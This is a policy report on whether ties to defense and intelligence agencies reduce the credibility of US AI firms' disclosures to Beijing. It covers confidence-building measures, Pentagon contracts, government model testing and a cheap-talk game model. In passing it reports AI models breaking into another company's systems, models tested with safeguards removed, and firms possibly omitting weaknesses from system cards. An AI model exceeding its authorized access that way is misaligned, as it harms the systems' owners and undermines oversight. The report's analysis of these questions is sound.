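# Do Defense and Intelligence Ties Make AI Firms' Disclosures Less Credible to Foreign Governments?

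## What do AI firms disclose, and what could a foreign government learn from it?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others publish test results, descriptions of safeguards, reports of things that went wrong, and accusations that somebody abroad has misused or copied a model. They write most of this for customers, regulators and the press, but foreign governments can read it too, and it could help them judge what the United States is building. The same companies sell to the American military and let government agencies test models before release. This report is about whether Beijing should believe what they publish, and whether it does.

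In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. This made the question practical, because the American side will often be passing on what a company has told it. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match almost word for word except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". The two sides also plan to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of November 17, EconoTimes could find no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

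### From troop movements to private laboratories

Diplomats call an arrangement like this a confidence-building measure. It is a usually non-binding step, such as a notification or a data exchange, that states take to reduce the risk of misreading each other. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2024) traces the term to the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in 1975. Armies on both sides of the Cold War held large exercises, and according to the OSCE, the security organization that grew out of the Helsinki process, the fear was that an exercise could turn into a surprise attack. So the signatories agreed to give 21 days' notice of maneuvers involving 25,000 troops or more. In January 1976, a British minister told Parliament that Britain and its NATO allies had given notice of seven maneuvers (Hansard,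 1976).

The Helsinki rules were weak. States could choose whether to invite observers, and the Soviet Union had to report only on a strip of its territory 250 kilometers deep. The 1986 agreement that replaced them was much tougher. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference*, states had to give each other 42 days' notice of activities with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, had to invite observers above 17,000 troops, and could not refuse an inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* (1986) reported that Moscow had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory. Lars Erik Lundin, in a later policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, points out that the agreement allowed very few inspections, and he does not think their main value lay in preventing surprise attacks. They mattered because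 a state that accepted them gave the others some reason to think it meant to comply.

All of this depended on conditions that AI does not meet. The ministry that sent the notice also commanded the troops, so it knew the facts and could answer for them. And 300 tanks in a field are hard to hide, whereas training a dangerous model looks much like any other heavy computing from outside a data center.

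The government's lack of command over AI developers is the more awkward of these problems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), following an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, contrasts nuclear weapons, whose development governments led, with AI, which private companies are building. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) says technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of firms, with the government "playing catch-up". An American official who wants to reassure China about a model therefore has to ask the firm first. Karson and Koh (2026), in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, accept this and propose that the State Department lead, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models and is the government's main contact with frontier developers.

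Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, conclude that measures once reserved for militaries and defense ministries now require the participation of AI laboratories. Two of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The essay treats the laboratories' participation as a clear benefit and does not address how a rival would regard a laboratory that also supplies the defense ministry.

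### Six measures, and how much each asks a rival to take on trust

In 2023, the same group had organized a workshop on possible confidence-building measures for AI, run by OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), propose six measures. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards, and red teaming means deliberately trying to get harmful behavior out of a model. The last column of the table gives this report's assessment of each measure from a rival's point of view; the workshop did not sort them this way.

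| Measure | What the parties do | What a rival takes on the firm's word |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Officials call each other to establish who or what caused an event | Whatever the firm told its government about the model |
| Incident sharing | Parties report accidents, near misses and misuse | Nearly everything, including that the list is complete |
| System cards | Developers publish a model's uses, limits and red-team results | Nearly everything, unless the rival can test the same version |
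| Content provenance and watermarks | Developers mark AI-made media so that others can trace it | Little, where a cryptographic record survives |
| Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | Both sides probe a model together, or rehearse a crisis | That the model on the table is the one in use |
| Sharing of datasets and evaluations | Laboratories exchange tests and examples of requests a model should refuse | How the firm's own model scored |

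System cards and incident reports depend most on the firm's word, as the workshop recognized. The proceedings note that a card often describes the base model, before the later training that makes it safer, while outsiders usually have access only to the later version. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the tests, and adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report. On incidents, the participants left open what would count as one, why anyone would join, and how the parties could ensure accurate reporting.

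Provenance looks better because a reader can check a cryptographic record without relying on anyone's opinion. Watermarks, the most widely available form of provenance in 2023, are weaker because a determined user can remove them by paraphrasing a text or add them to authentic material. They also only indicate whether a machine made something, which reveals little about what the model's owner is planning.

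Joint red teaming requires a rival to take the least on faith, because its own people watch the model behave. The workshop recommended it as a support for system cards for that reason. But according to the proceedings, states find even simulation exercises hard to organize where trust is low, so starting joint red teaming also takes a good deal of trust. Hotlines work only if someone answers. Karson and Koh note that American calls went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and again after the 2001 air collision near Hainan.

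### Five kinds of disclosure

"Disclosure" here means any information a developer releases, to the public or to a government, about its models, tests, incidents or users. This section sorts disclosures into five kinds by what the firm asserts rather than by diplomatic format, because that is more useful for judging whether a foreign government would believe them. A rival government can check some kinds much more easily than others.

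Capability claims describe what a model can do, such as how many flaws it finds in a body of software. A rival wants to know about the strongest model a country has, and whether that model would help with a cyberattack or a weapons program. It can test a released model if it can get access, but it can't test one that the firm keeps in-house. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) lists China's access to American models among the issues that US-China talks still have to settle. Shoker and colleagues warned in 2024 that red teaming and evaluations give only a partial view of a large model. Testing can therefore prove that a model has an ability, but it may miss abilities that the model has.

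Safety claims are harder to check because they predict that something will not happen, such as a model helping a terrorist make a pathogen, thieves getting the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or the system escaping its operators' control. One successful attack on the safeguards would refute such a claim, but outsiders cannot confirm it from the published text because the security and monitoring are inside the company. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) describes public disclosure about common practices in AI development as minimal. Yet China appears to care about the safety of American models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint (2026) that the Chinese side has expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

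When a firm admits a fault or incident, a rival government will want to know whether the event was an accident or an attack, and what the firm left out. It may be able to check whether the event was an accident if its own networks were affected. Shoker and colleagues point out in their 2024 essay that a developer's statement that a flaw caused an accident may also be more believable if the developer had already published the flaw. Neither kind of evidence helps the government find out what the firm left out.

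Experience with the Biological Weapons Convention gives little reason to expect complete disclosures. Its members are supposed to file forms on their own biological activities, but Puscas describes the filings as scant and inconsistent, with some errors caused only by haste or poor coordination between agencies. A rival that finds a mistake in an incident report therefore cannot be sure the mistake was deliberate.

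Incident reports are also written for domestic authorities rather than foreign governments. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes such reporting duties in both countries: California's SB 53 covers stolen weights and loss of control, New York's RAISE Act allows about 72 hours, and Chinese rules also require rapid reporting. The reports can be detailed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories of the European code of practice must give the authorities a timeline, the chain of events, the model's role and a root cause analysis, with the first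 report due within 2 to 15 days. A rival government sees only what the firm or its government then chooses to pass on.

In some disclosures, AI firms accuse foreign actors. In April 2026 the OECD's *US AI Firms Collaborate to Counter Unauthorized Model Distillation by Chinese Companies* (2026) recorded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were acting together against Chinese firms that had allegedly copied their models by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. The Chinese government would want to see the evidence and learn whether American intelligence helped gather it. It is also the only foreign government that might establish the truth itself, by questioning its own companies, though it has an obvious motive to deny what it finds. Third countries can neither question those companies nor establish the truth themselves. Karson and Koh would keep attribution,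 the naming of a responsible party, out of the incident channel altogether.

The last kind of disclosure is a statement that a firm is complying with a limit, such as a promise to train nothing above a certain size or to release nothing without certain protections. A rival wants to know that the limit holds in secret projects as well as announced ones, and it can check very little of this from abroad. So far there are few such commitments to check. Employees at American laboratories called in 2026 for "pacing the frontier", but the Center for American Progress (2026) noted that neither of the two companies it discussed had instituted a formal pause. Where firms have committed to thresholds, they report to their own government. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition of the same indicator quotes Anthropic's commitment to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needs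 stronger protections than the company's second safety level.

### Independence against enforceability

*Credibility* is both how much a statement should change the beliefs of the government that reads it and how much it does. These can differ, since an accurate report may persuade nobody. *Independence* is a firm's freedom to publish or withhold information without direction from its government, and foreigners may overestimate or underestimate it. *Enforceability* means that someone can detect a false or missing disclosure and penalize the firm for it. *National-security entanglement* consists of the contracts, shared staff, model access, joint operations and legal exposure that bind a firm to its state's defense and intelligence agencies.

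The case against entanglement is that a company's report is useful to Beijing only if it might differ from what the American government would have said. A participant in the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the two governments do not trust one another on these issues and meet out of mutual interest. If the American government buys a company's models, sees them before anyone else and can order silence about some of them, it could let the company publish reassuring reports and hold the others back. Even if every published report were true, a reader who could not see the withheld ones would have good reason to discount what was published. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in the Jewish World Review (2026) that Chinese officials still need persuading that AI safety is not another name for holding China back. A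 safety report from a military supplier is unlikely to persuade them.

The case for entanglement starts from the fact that a fully independent firm is also unsupervised. Its wish to impress investors and frighten competitors gives it motives to overstate what a model can do and play down what went wrong, and Beijing is badly placed to detect this. CNAS expects voluntary information-sharing with the government to prove insufficient as firms have more to lose from openness, and firms that withhold information from their own government are unlikely to share more with a foreign one. The Chinese worry that Singer reports is likewise about too little state control over the laboratories. The Stockholm rules worked through governments that could command their armies, whereas a company cannot sign on behalf of the United States and can drop a voluntary limit whenever its board changes its mind. Asia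 Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and authorize follow-through, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

The same act can often be used to argue both for and against a firm's credibility. When a firm gives an unreleased model to a government testing unit, the unit might catch the firm in a lie, but it also works for the state whose intentions Beijing is trying to read. An American legislator may therefore see a company that has been audited, while a Chinese analyst may see one that has agreed with Washington on what to say.

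## How closely do American AI firms work with defense and intelligence agencies?

The large American developers have been Pentagon contractors since July 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The official announcements gave few details. Many more came out in September 2026, after a news site sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received more than 400 pages of contract papers. The government had heavily redacted many of them, but the remaining text, quoted at length in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), shows a closer relationship than a sale of software.

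Ties to a defense or intelligence agency could affect what a firm publishes. The agency might ask for secrecy, or the firm might avoid embarrassing the agency without being asked. The ties might also have no effect. The existence of a contract doesn't show which of these is true, so its terms matter.

### What the Pentagon bought

All four contracts contain a two-way information-sharing clause. The firms provide their best models, advise the military on AI strategy, and brief officials on how models perform and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. In return, the firms may receive test datasets, and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". A firm might delay a model or leave something out of its system card because of what officers told it in a briefing, and might not be free to say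 why. The released papers contain no evidence that this has happened.

The contracts also call for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the firms try to predict what could go wrong with future models so that the military can avoid a "strategic surprise". A firm can therefore describe the same dangers twice, once to the Pentagon and once to everybody else. A foreign government sees only the public account and cannot tell whether it matches the Pentagon's.

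Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the firms' risk forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favored risks that suit the firms, such as an AI arms race. If she is right, the Pentagon may be learning little that the public doesn't know, and a rival reading the firms' warnings should worry about exaggeration at least as much as concealment.

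The relationship deepened in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted AI firms' models on its classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. OpenAI signed on February 27. Its amended contract provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in the field. The government redacted the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but they don't include the firms' classified-network contracts, which The Intercept was still waiting for. *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* (Hashim, 2026) reports that by May the Pentagon had deals with seven companies for classified and other special networks, including Microsoft,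 Nvidia and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

Outsiders disagreed about which agencies OpenAI's deal covered. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) in March that he had no confidence in the language OpenAI had made public and did not believe parts of it. He noted that excluding the Pentagon's spy agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would ostensibly keep the company's tools out of urgent intelligence analysis. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

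### A second version of the model

One document in the release is very important for system cards because it describes "OpenAI Mission Models", built for national security work, which would have "minimal refusal rates". These models would refuse as few military requests as possible, whereas ordinary models refuse many requests for safety reasons.

OpenAI says it rejected that language and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon says no active contract with the company does. The history in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) is messier. The reporters had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the papers they received carried a draft mark. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told them hours later to disregard that, and days later wrote that it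 was not final. Neither side has produced the correct text. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it states in both articles.)

The denials may well be accurate. But OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the clause, and the February 27 contract still has the heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", with the text beneath it blacked out. Even an accurate system card for the public version of a model doesn't show a foreign defense ministry how a military version behaves, and the military version is the one that matters to a rival.

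In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for this kind of work. The company drew them up with help from David Kris, whom it calls a leading national security expert, and after listening sessions with staff, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). They rule out three things:

- mass domestic surveillance
- high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, without appropriate human judgment
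- uses that evade the law or official oversight

OpenAI does not exclude intelligence operations, offensive military operations or help with choosing targets, though it promises closer review of targeting. Read on their own, its principles look looser on weapons than the limits it had announced for its Pentagon contract. Those limits forbid any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, while the principles allow a system to select and engage targets if humans have given "appropriate" authorization. OpenAI says the two are consistent.

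The document makes OpenAI's sympathies clear to Chinese officials. It says the company's duty is to all of humanity, but it calls the United States OpenAI's "home jurisdiction" and warns that the balance of power could shift against democracies if they lack advanced AI. The principles contain no promise to disclose safety reports, test results or incident notices for models in government hands. OpenAI expects its decisions on particular projects to build up a body of "case law", which it commits to sharing with its own staff, as far as legal and security obligations allow, but not with the public.

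OpenAI also accepts that in highly sensitive settings its ability to see how agencies use its models "may appropriately be limited". Developers may therefore be unable to report military accidents involving their models. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

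### People who have worked on both sides

Sasha Baker, who runs national security policy at OpenAI, used to be the Pentagon's acting under secretary for policy. Her counterpart at Anthropic, Tarun Chhabra, coordinated the Biden White House's strategy for technology competition with China. Both appeared on a Stanford podcast, where the host introduced them as former colleagues (the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*). Chhabra described his job as preparing policymakers for what is coming in AI and getting the best technology to them for national security. Baker said she spends her days talking to governments about the uses and dangers of AI.

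People with these careers could affect a firm's disclosures through their judgment and habits, without anyone ordering them to. This is most likely when a firm accuses foreign actors. On the podcast, Chhabra called Chinese firms' distillation of American models "industrial espionage", thanked OpenAI for exposing it, and welcomed the administration's decision to treat it as a security issue. He may be right on the facts, but a Chinese official will still notice that he recently worked on American strategy against China.

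However, the two did not sound as if they were repeating an agreed message. Baker pointed out that some distillation is legitimate and that China's researchers would build very capable models without it. She and Chhabra both served under Biden, and their old jobs give them no obvious connection to the Trump White House.

Some people have also moved from AI firms into government. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, is head of AI safety at the testing unit CAISI. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which suggests that the government does not treat the company as an arm of the state.

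### What the testers see

CAISI has testing arrangements with five developers. On May 5, 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the unit since the Biden years, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. (The government has since renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

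NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that developers often hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators can't measure a model's dangerous capabilities when it refuses their requests. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and a task force of national security experts from different agencies gives regular feedback. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May, CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not been released.

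These arrangements help the government catch a firm in a lie. They also let officials from several agencies see a model's full ability to attack computers before the public gets even the restricted version. Beijing could reasonably care about this early access as much as about the safety findings. The announcement doesn't mention whether a developer may publish what CAISI tells it.

CAISI does not present itself as neutral either. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers unclassified evaluations and coordination with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also includes representing American interests abroad and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Promoting national interests is ordinary for a government office, but it makes CAISI's approval of an American model less credible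 in Beijing.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump gave the security agencies a larger role through an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that set up a new process for models with strong hacking abilities.

The process starts with a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA were to build it and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, is only to be consulted about the process.

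Under a voluntary framework, a developer may then ask whether a model it is building would count as covered. It can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get a covered model early, for example to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before those partners get it. Gizmodo reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

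The order explicitly does not authorize any mandatory license or clearance for developing, publishing or releasing a model, so a firm can formally decline the whole process and publish what it likes. But the administration has other tools, and within weeks it used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models. A firm that depends on officials' goodwill may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request, including a request to keep quiet.

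Two passages could affect what a firm discloses. The first tells agencies to share the results of the classified tests with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. That phrase most naturally refers to deciding which models are covered, and Fortune reads it that way. In a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd took it to mean that the director also decides when to share results. On either reading, a developer could learn its model's score but be unable to publish it.

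The other passage makes government access subject to "nondisclosure requirements". The surrounding words are about confidentiality and intellectual property, which suggests that the requirements are mainly meant to stop officials from leaking the firm's secrets. They could also stop the firm from talking about the review. The framework should specify whether they do, but the White House has not published it.

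The White House finished the framework by the August deadline, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The companies at the White House meeting agreed to it. Fortune (2026) found that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners would stay private. Sources told Axios that the framework covers only closed models, not open ones, whose weights anyone can download (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). In another Fortune (2026) story, Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules".

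The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then an advocacy group had sued for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they were almost entirely redacted but named two White House officials who took part in the discussions.

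When a firm and the government together choose which trusted partners see a powerful model first, they also choose who can contradict the firm's account of it. A list of American agencies, infrastructure companies and allies might be sensible for fixing software, but it would include nobody whose word a rival government trusted.

### Who decides what the public sees

The government has interfered most visibly with its own reports. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer. In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's summary of the story names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one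 of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI was to keep testing and share the results within the government.

The White House did not confirm the order, and its spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were helping to carry out the president's AI agenda. Members of both parties took the report seriously. On June 26, Budd asked that CAISI be as free as possible to publish. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sent a letter demanding to know why the web page was missing and why the reports had been blocked (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

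Yet CAISI kept publishing. NIST lists the unit's output on its website, and the dates show a pattern.

| Date in 2026 | What appeared or changed | Whose models |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese |
| May 5 | Announcement of three testing agreements | American |
| Later in May | Commerce Department removes its page on those agreements | American |
| June 9 | Wall Street Journal reports the order to pause publication | Not specified |
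| July 17 | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Chinese |
| July 23 | Joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute | Chinese |
| After August 14 | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Chinese |
| October 28 | Chemistry-risk benchmark from the company Scale AI, through a partnership with the unit | None |
| November 24 | Draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its user | None |

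The unit still publishes on methods, so the Associated Press went too far in November when it reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the unit "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI), and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the chemistry test as a tool for government agencies. The unit also publishes on Chinese models, but since June it has released no assessment devoted to an American one.

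The assessments of Chinese models use American models for comparison. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with named systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mostly omits the names, but reports that the strongest American models, with their safeguards switched off, completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network. A Chinese analyst can learn something about American capabilities from this result, but can't tell which company's system card to check it against.

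The June order may explain less of this pattern than it seems to. Most of the evaluations of particular models that CAISI publicized in the previous year, including two rounds on DeepSeek's, were also of Chinese models. Older entries on NIST's list do include two pre-release tests, which the American and British institutes ran together when CAISI had its Biden-era name. By May, CAISI had already done more than 40 evaluations and made only a handful public. If the Journal's sources are right, the order made this practice a requirement and moved the decision from CAISI to the White House.

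Political control has tightened since. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns as director, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some observers think this could bring CAISI more money and influence, while others fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. Politics evidently also affects which topics CAISI reports on, even when the findings would embarrass China. Khanna complained that it no longer published its findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although studying them was part of the administration's own AI plan.

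### Do officials shape the firms' own reports?

All of this concerns what the government publishes about the firms' models. There is much less evidence that the government shapes what the firms themselves publish. None of the contracts, orders or letters described above shows an official editing a system card, blocking an incident notice or dictating an accusation.

There is some evidence that the government doesn't dictate what AI firms say publicly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models. Both admissions came just as the White House was finishing its framework, and they must have been unwelcome to officials who wanted to show that voluntary rules were enough. OpenAI also publicly asked for a stronger CAISI in the same weeks that the administration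 was reportedly silencing it.

Transformer noted that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by Britain's institute but none found by CAISI, which also tests these companies' models. The British institute may simply have found more, since it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. CAISI may also have reported problems that the firms chose to leave out, or that it was not allowed to let them publish. The cards don't show which explanation is correct.

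Pressure on a company through a classified score or a nondisclosure term would leave no public trace, whereas pressure on a government website shows when a page vanishes or an expected report never comes. If the NSA director finds that a new model crosses the secret threshold, its developer may know this and still publish a system card that doesn't mention it. A reader in Beijing could not tell that card from one for a model that had never come near the threshold.

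## Why would ties to a state make a true report less believable?

A government that cannot watch a company test its models has to judge the company's report by asking what the company would have published if the results had been worse. If the company would have called a dangerous model safe, its report that a model is safe is weak evidence, even when the report is true. Ties to a state matter because they could change what the company publishes about dangerous models, and a foreign government can only guess by how much.

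### Cheap talk from a biased firm

Economists analyze this problem with a game that Crawford and Sobel introduced in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The game models cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener cannot check. A sender who knows a fact sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both.

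Suppose the sender is an American AI firm and the receiver is the Chinese government. The model's true safety is a number t between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (harmless), and Beijing initially considers every value equally likely. Beijing chooses a response a, which runs from drastic countermeasures at 0 to none at 1. It wants the response to fit the facts, so it loses (a − t)². The firm wants Beijing to respond as if the model were somewhat safer than it is, so the firm loses (a − t − b)², where b is the firm's bias and is known to both sides.

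If Beijing believed exact figures, the firm would add b to each one. Beijing would learn to subtract b, the firm would add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that only coarse messages can be believed, each covering a range of values, such as "low", "middle" and "high". Coarse messages work because the firm can't exaggerate slightly. It would have to send the next message up, and if the ranges are wide enough, that would make Beijing more relaxed than even the firm wants.

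A firm whose model is on the border between two ranges must be equally willing to send either message. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the game to test the honesty of language models, gives the resulting formulas. Each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest range has length ℓ, then N ranges have a total length of Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b. Since this total must equal 1 and ℓ must be positive, the number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

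With a bias of 1/20, three ranges give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the firm can send three different messages. With a bias of 1/10, two ranges give 0.4 and three give 1.2, so it can send two. With a bias of 1/4, two ranges give exactly 1, which leaves the lower range with no length. The firm then sends the same message whatever the truth is, so Beijing learns nothing from it.

| Bias b | Messages | What each message covers | Reduction in Beijing's average squared error |
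|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 | 81% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0 to 0.3; 0.3 to 1 | 63% |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0% |

The ranges are unequal, so this firm's bad news is more precise than its good news. With a bias of 1/20, the message for the most dangerous models covers about an eighth of the scale, while the message for the safest covers more than half of it.

The firm suffers from its own bias too. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the firm learns the truth, both sides prefer the outcome with the most messages. An honest firm therefore has a reason to look for something better than talk, such as a costly signal, an act so expensive that a firm with other intentions would be unlikely to perform it. (The theory has held up, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, had to repair the proof of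 its main theorem.)

The original game has one listener, but a system card has many. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) adds witnesses, who change the sender's effective bias. In the paper's example with one witness, a bias of δ grows to δ + δ². If δ is 0.08, the bias rises to 0.0864, and the sender, who can send three distinct messages in private, can send only two in front of the witness. An AI firm that writes for its investors, the Pentagon and Beijing at once could lose precision in the same way, even if it would have been fairly frank with any of them alone.

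### A tied firm and an independent one

In Crawford and Sobel's game, bias can be large or small, and the reader knows how large it is. A simpler example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how a single report affects a reader's beliefs.

In a hypothetical case, Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that a new American model is dangerous. An independent firm reports danger for 80% of dangerous models and, through error or excessive caution, for 10% of safe ones. A firm with close ties to its state reports danger for only 30% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. Each firm reports on 200 models, half of them dangerous.

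The independent firm calls 110 models safe, and 20 of these are dangerous. Its "safe" report should therefore lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 50% to 18%. The tied firm calls 168 models safe, and 70 of these are dangerous, so its report should lower the estimate only to 42%, even if it tested this particular model honestly and well.

Reports of danger, by contrast, are more believable when they come from the tied firm, which rarely reports bad news. The independent firm issues 90 such reports, of which 80 are right, so a report from it raises Beijing's belief in the danger to 89%. The tied firm issues 32, of which 30 are right, so its report raises that belief to 94%.

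This leaves Beijing worse off. Each warning becomes slightly more convincing, but Beijing gets about a third as many, and the reassurances, which are far more common, lose most of their value. A reader who believed every report would misjudge 30 of the independent firm's 200 models and 72 of the tied firm's.

Ties don't always make warnings more convincing, either. They do here because they cut false alarms by a factor of five but correct warnings by less than a factor of three. If the tied firm raised false alarms about 4% of safe models instead of 2%, its warnings would raise belief to 88%, slightly less than the independent firm's would. The original numbers are based on the assumption that a firm under official pressure publishes bad news only when it is sure of it or when the news is about to come out anyway. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured it for AI firms.

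### Why listen to a biased source?

Political scientists have long argued that biased advisers can be useful. In a 1985 article in *The Journal of Politics*, Calvert modeled a rational decision-maker relying on imperfect advice. He found that under reasonable conditions this person should seek out sources biased toward what they already favor, even if those sources are no easier to consult. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. For example, a president should probably listen if the most hawkish general advises against a war.

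For the same reason, a disclosure is easier to believe when it harms the firm or state making it. The Chinese government should find a Pentagon contractor more believable when it reports that its safeguards failed than when it reports that they worked.

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) concludes that a mediator in an international dispute is believable when counseling restraint only if it is to some extent on the side of the party it is advising. A mediator can prevent a war by persuading one side that the other is willing to fight, so that the first side asks for less. But a neutral mediator who only wants peace has a reason to say this to both sides whether or not it is true, so neither side should believe it.

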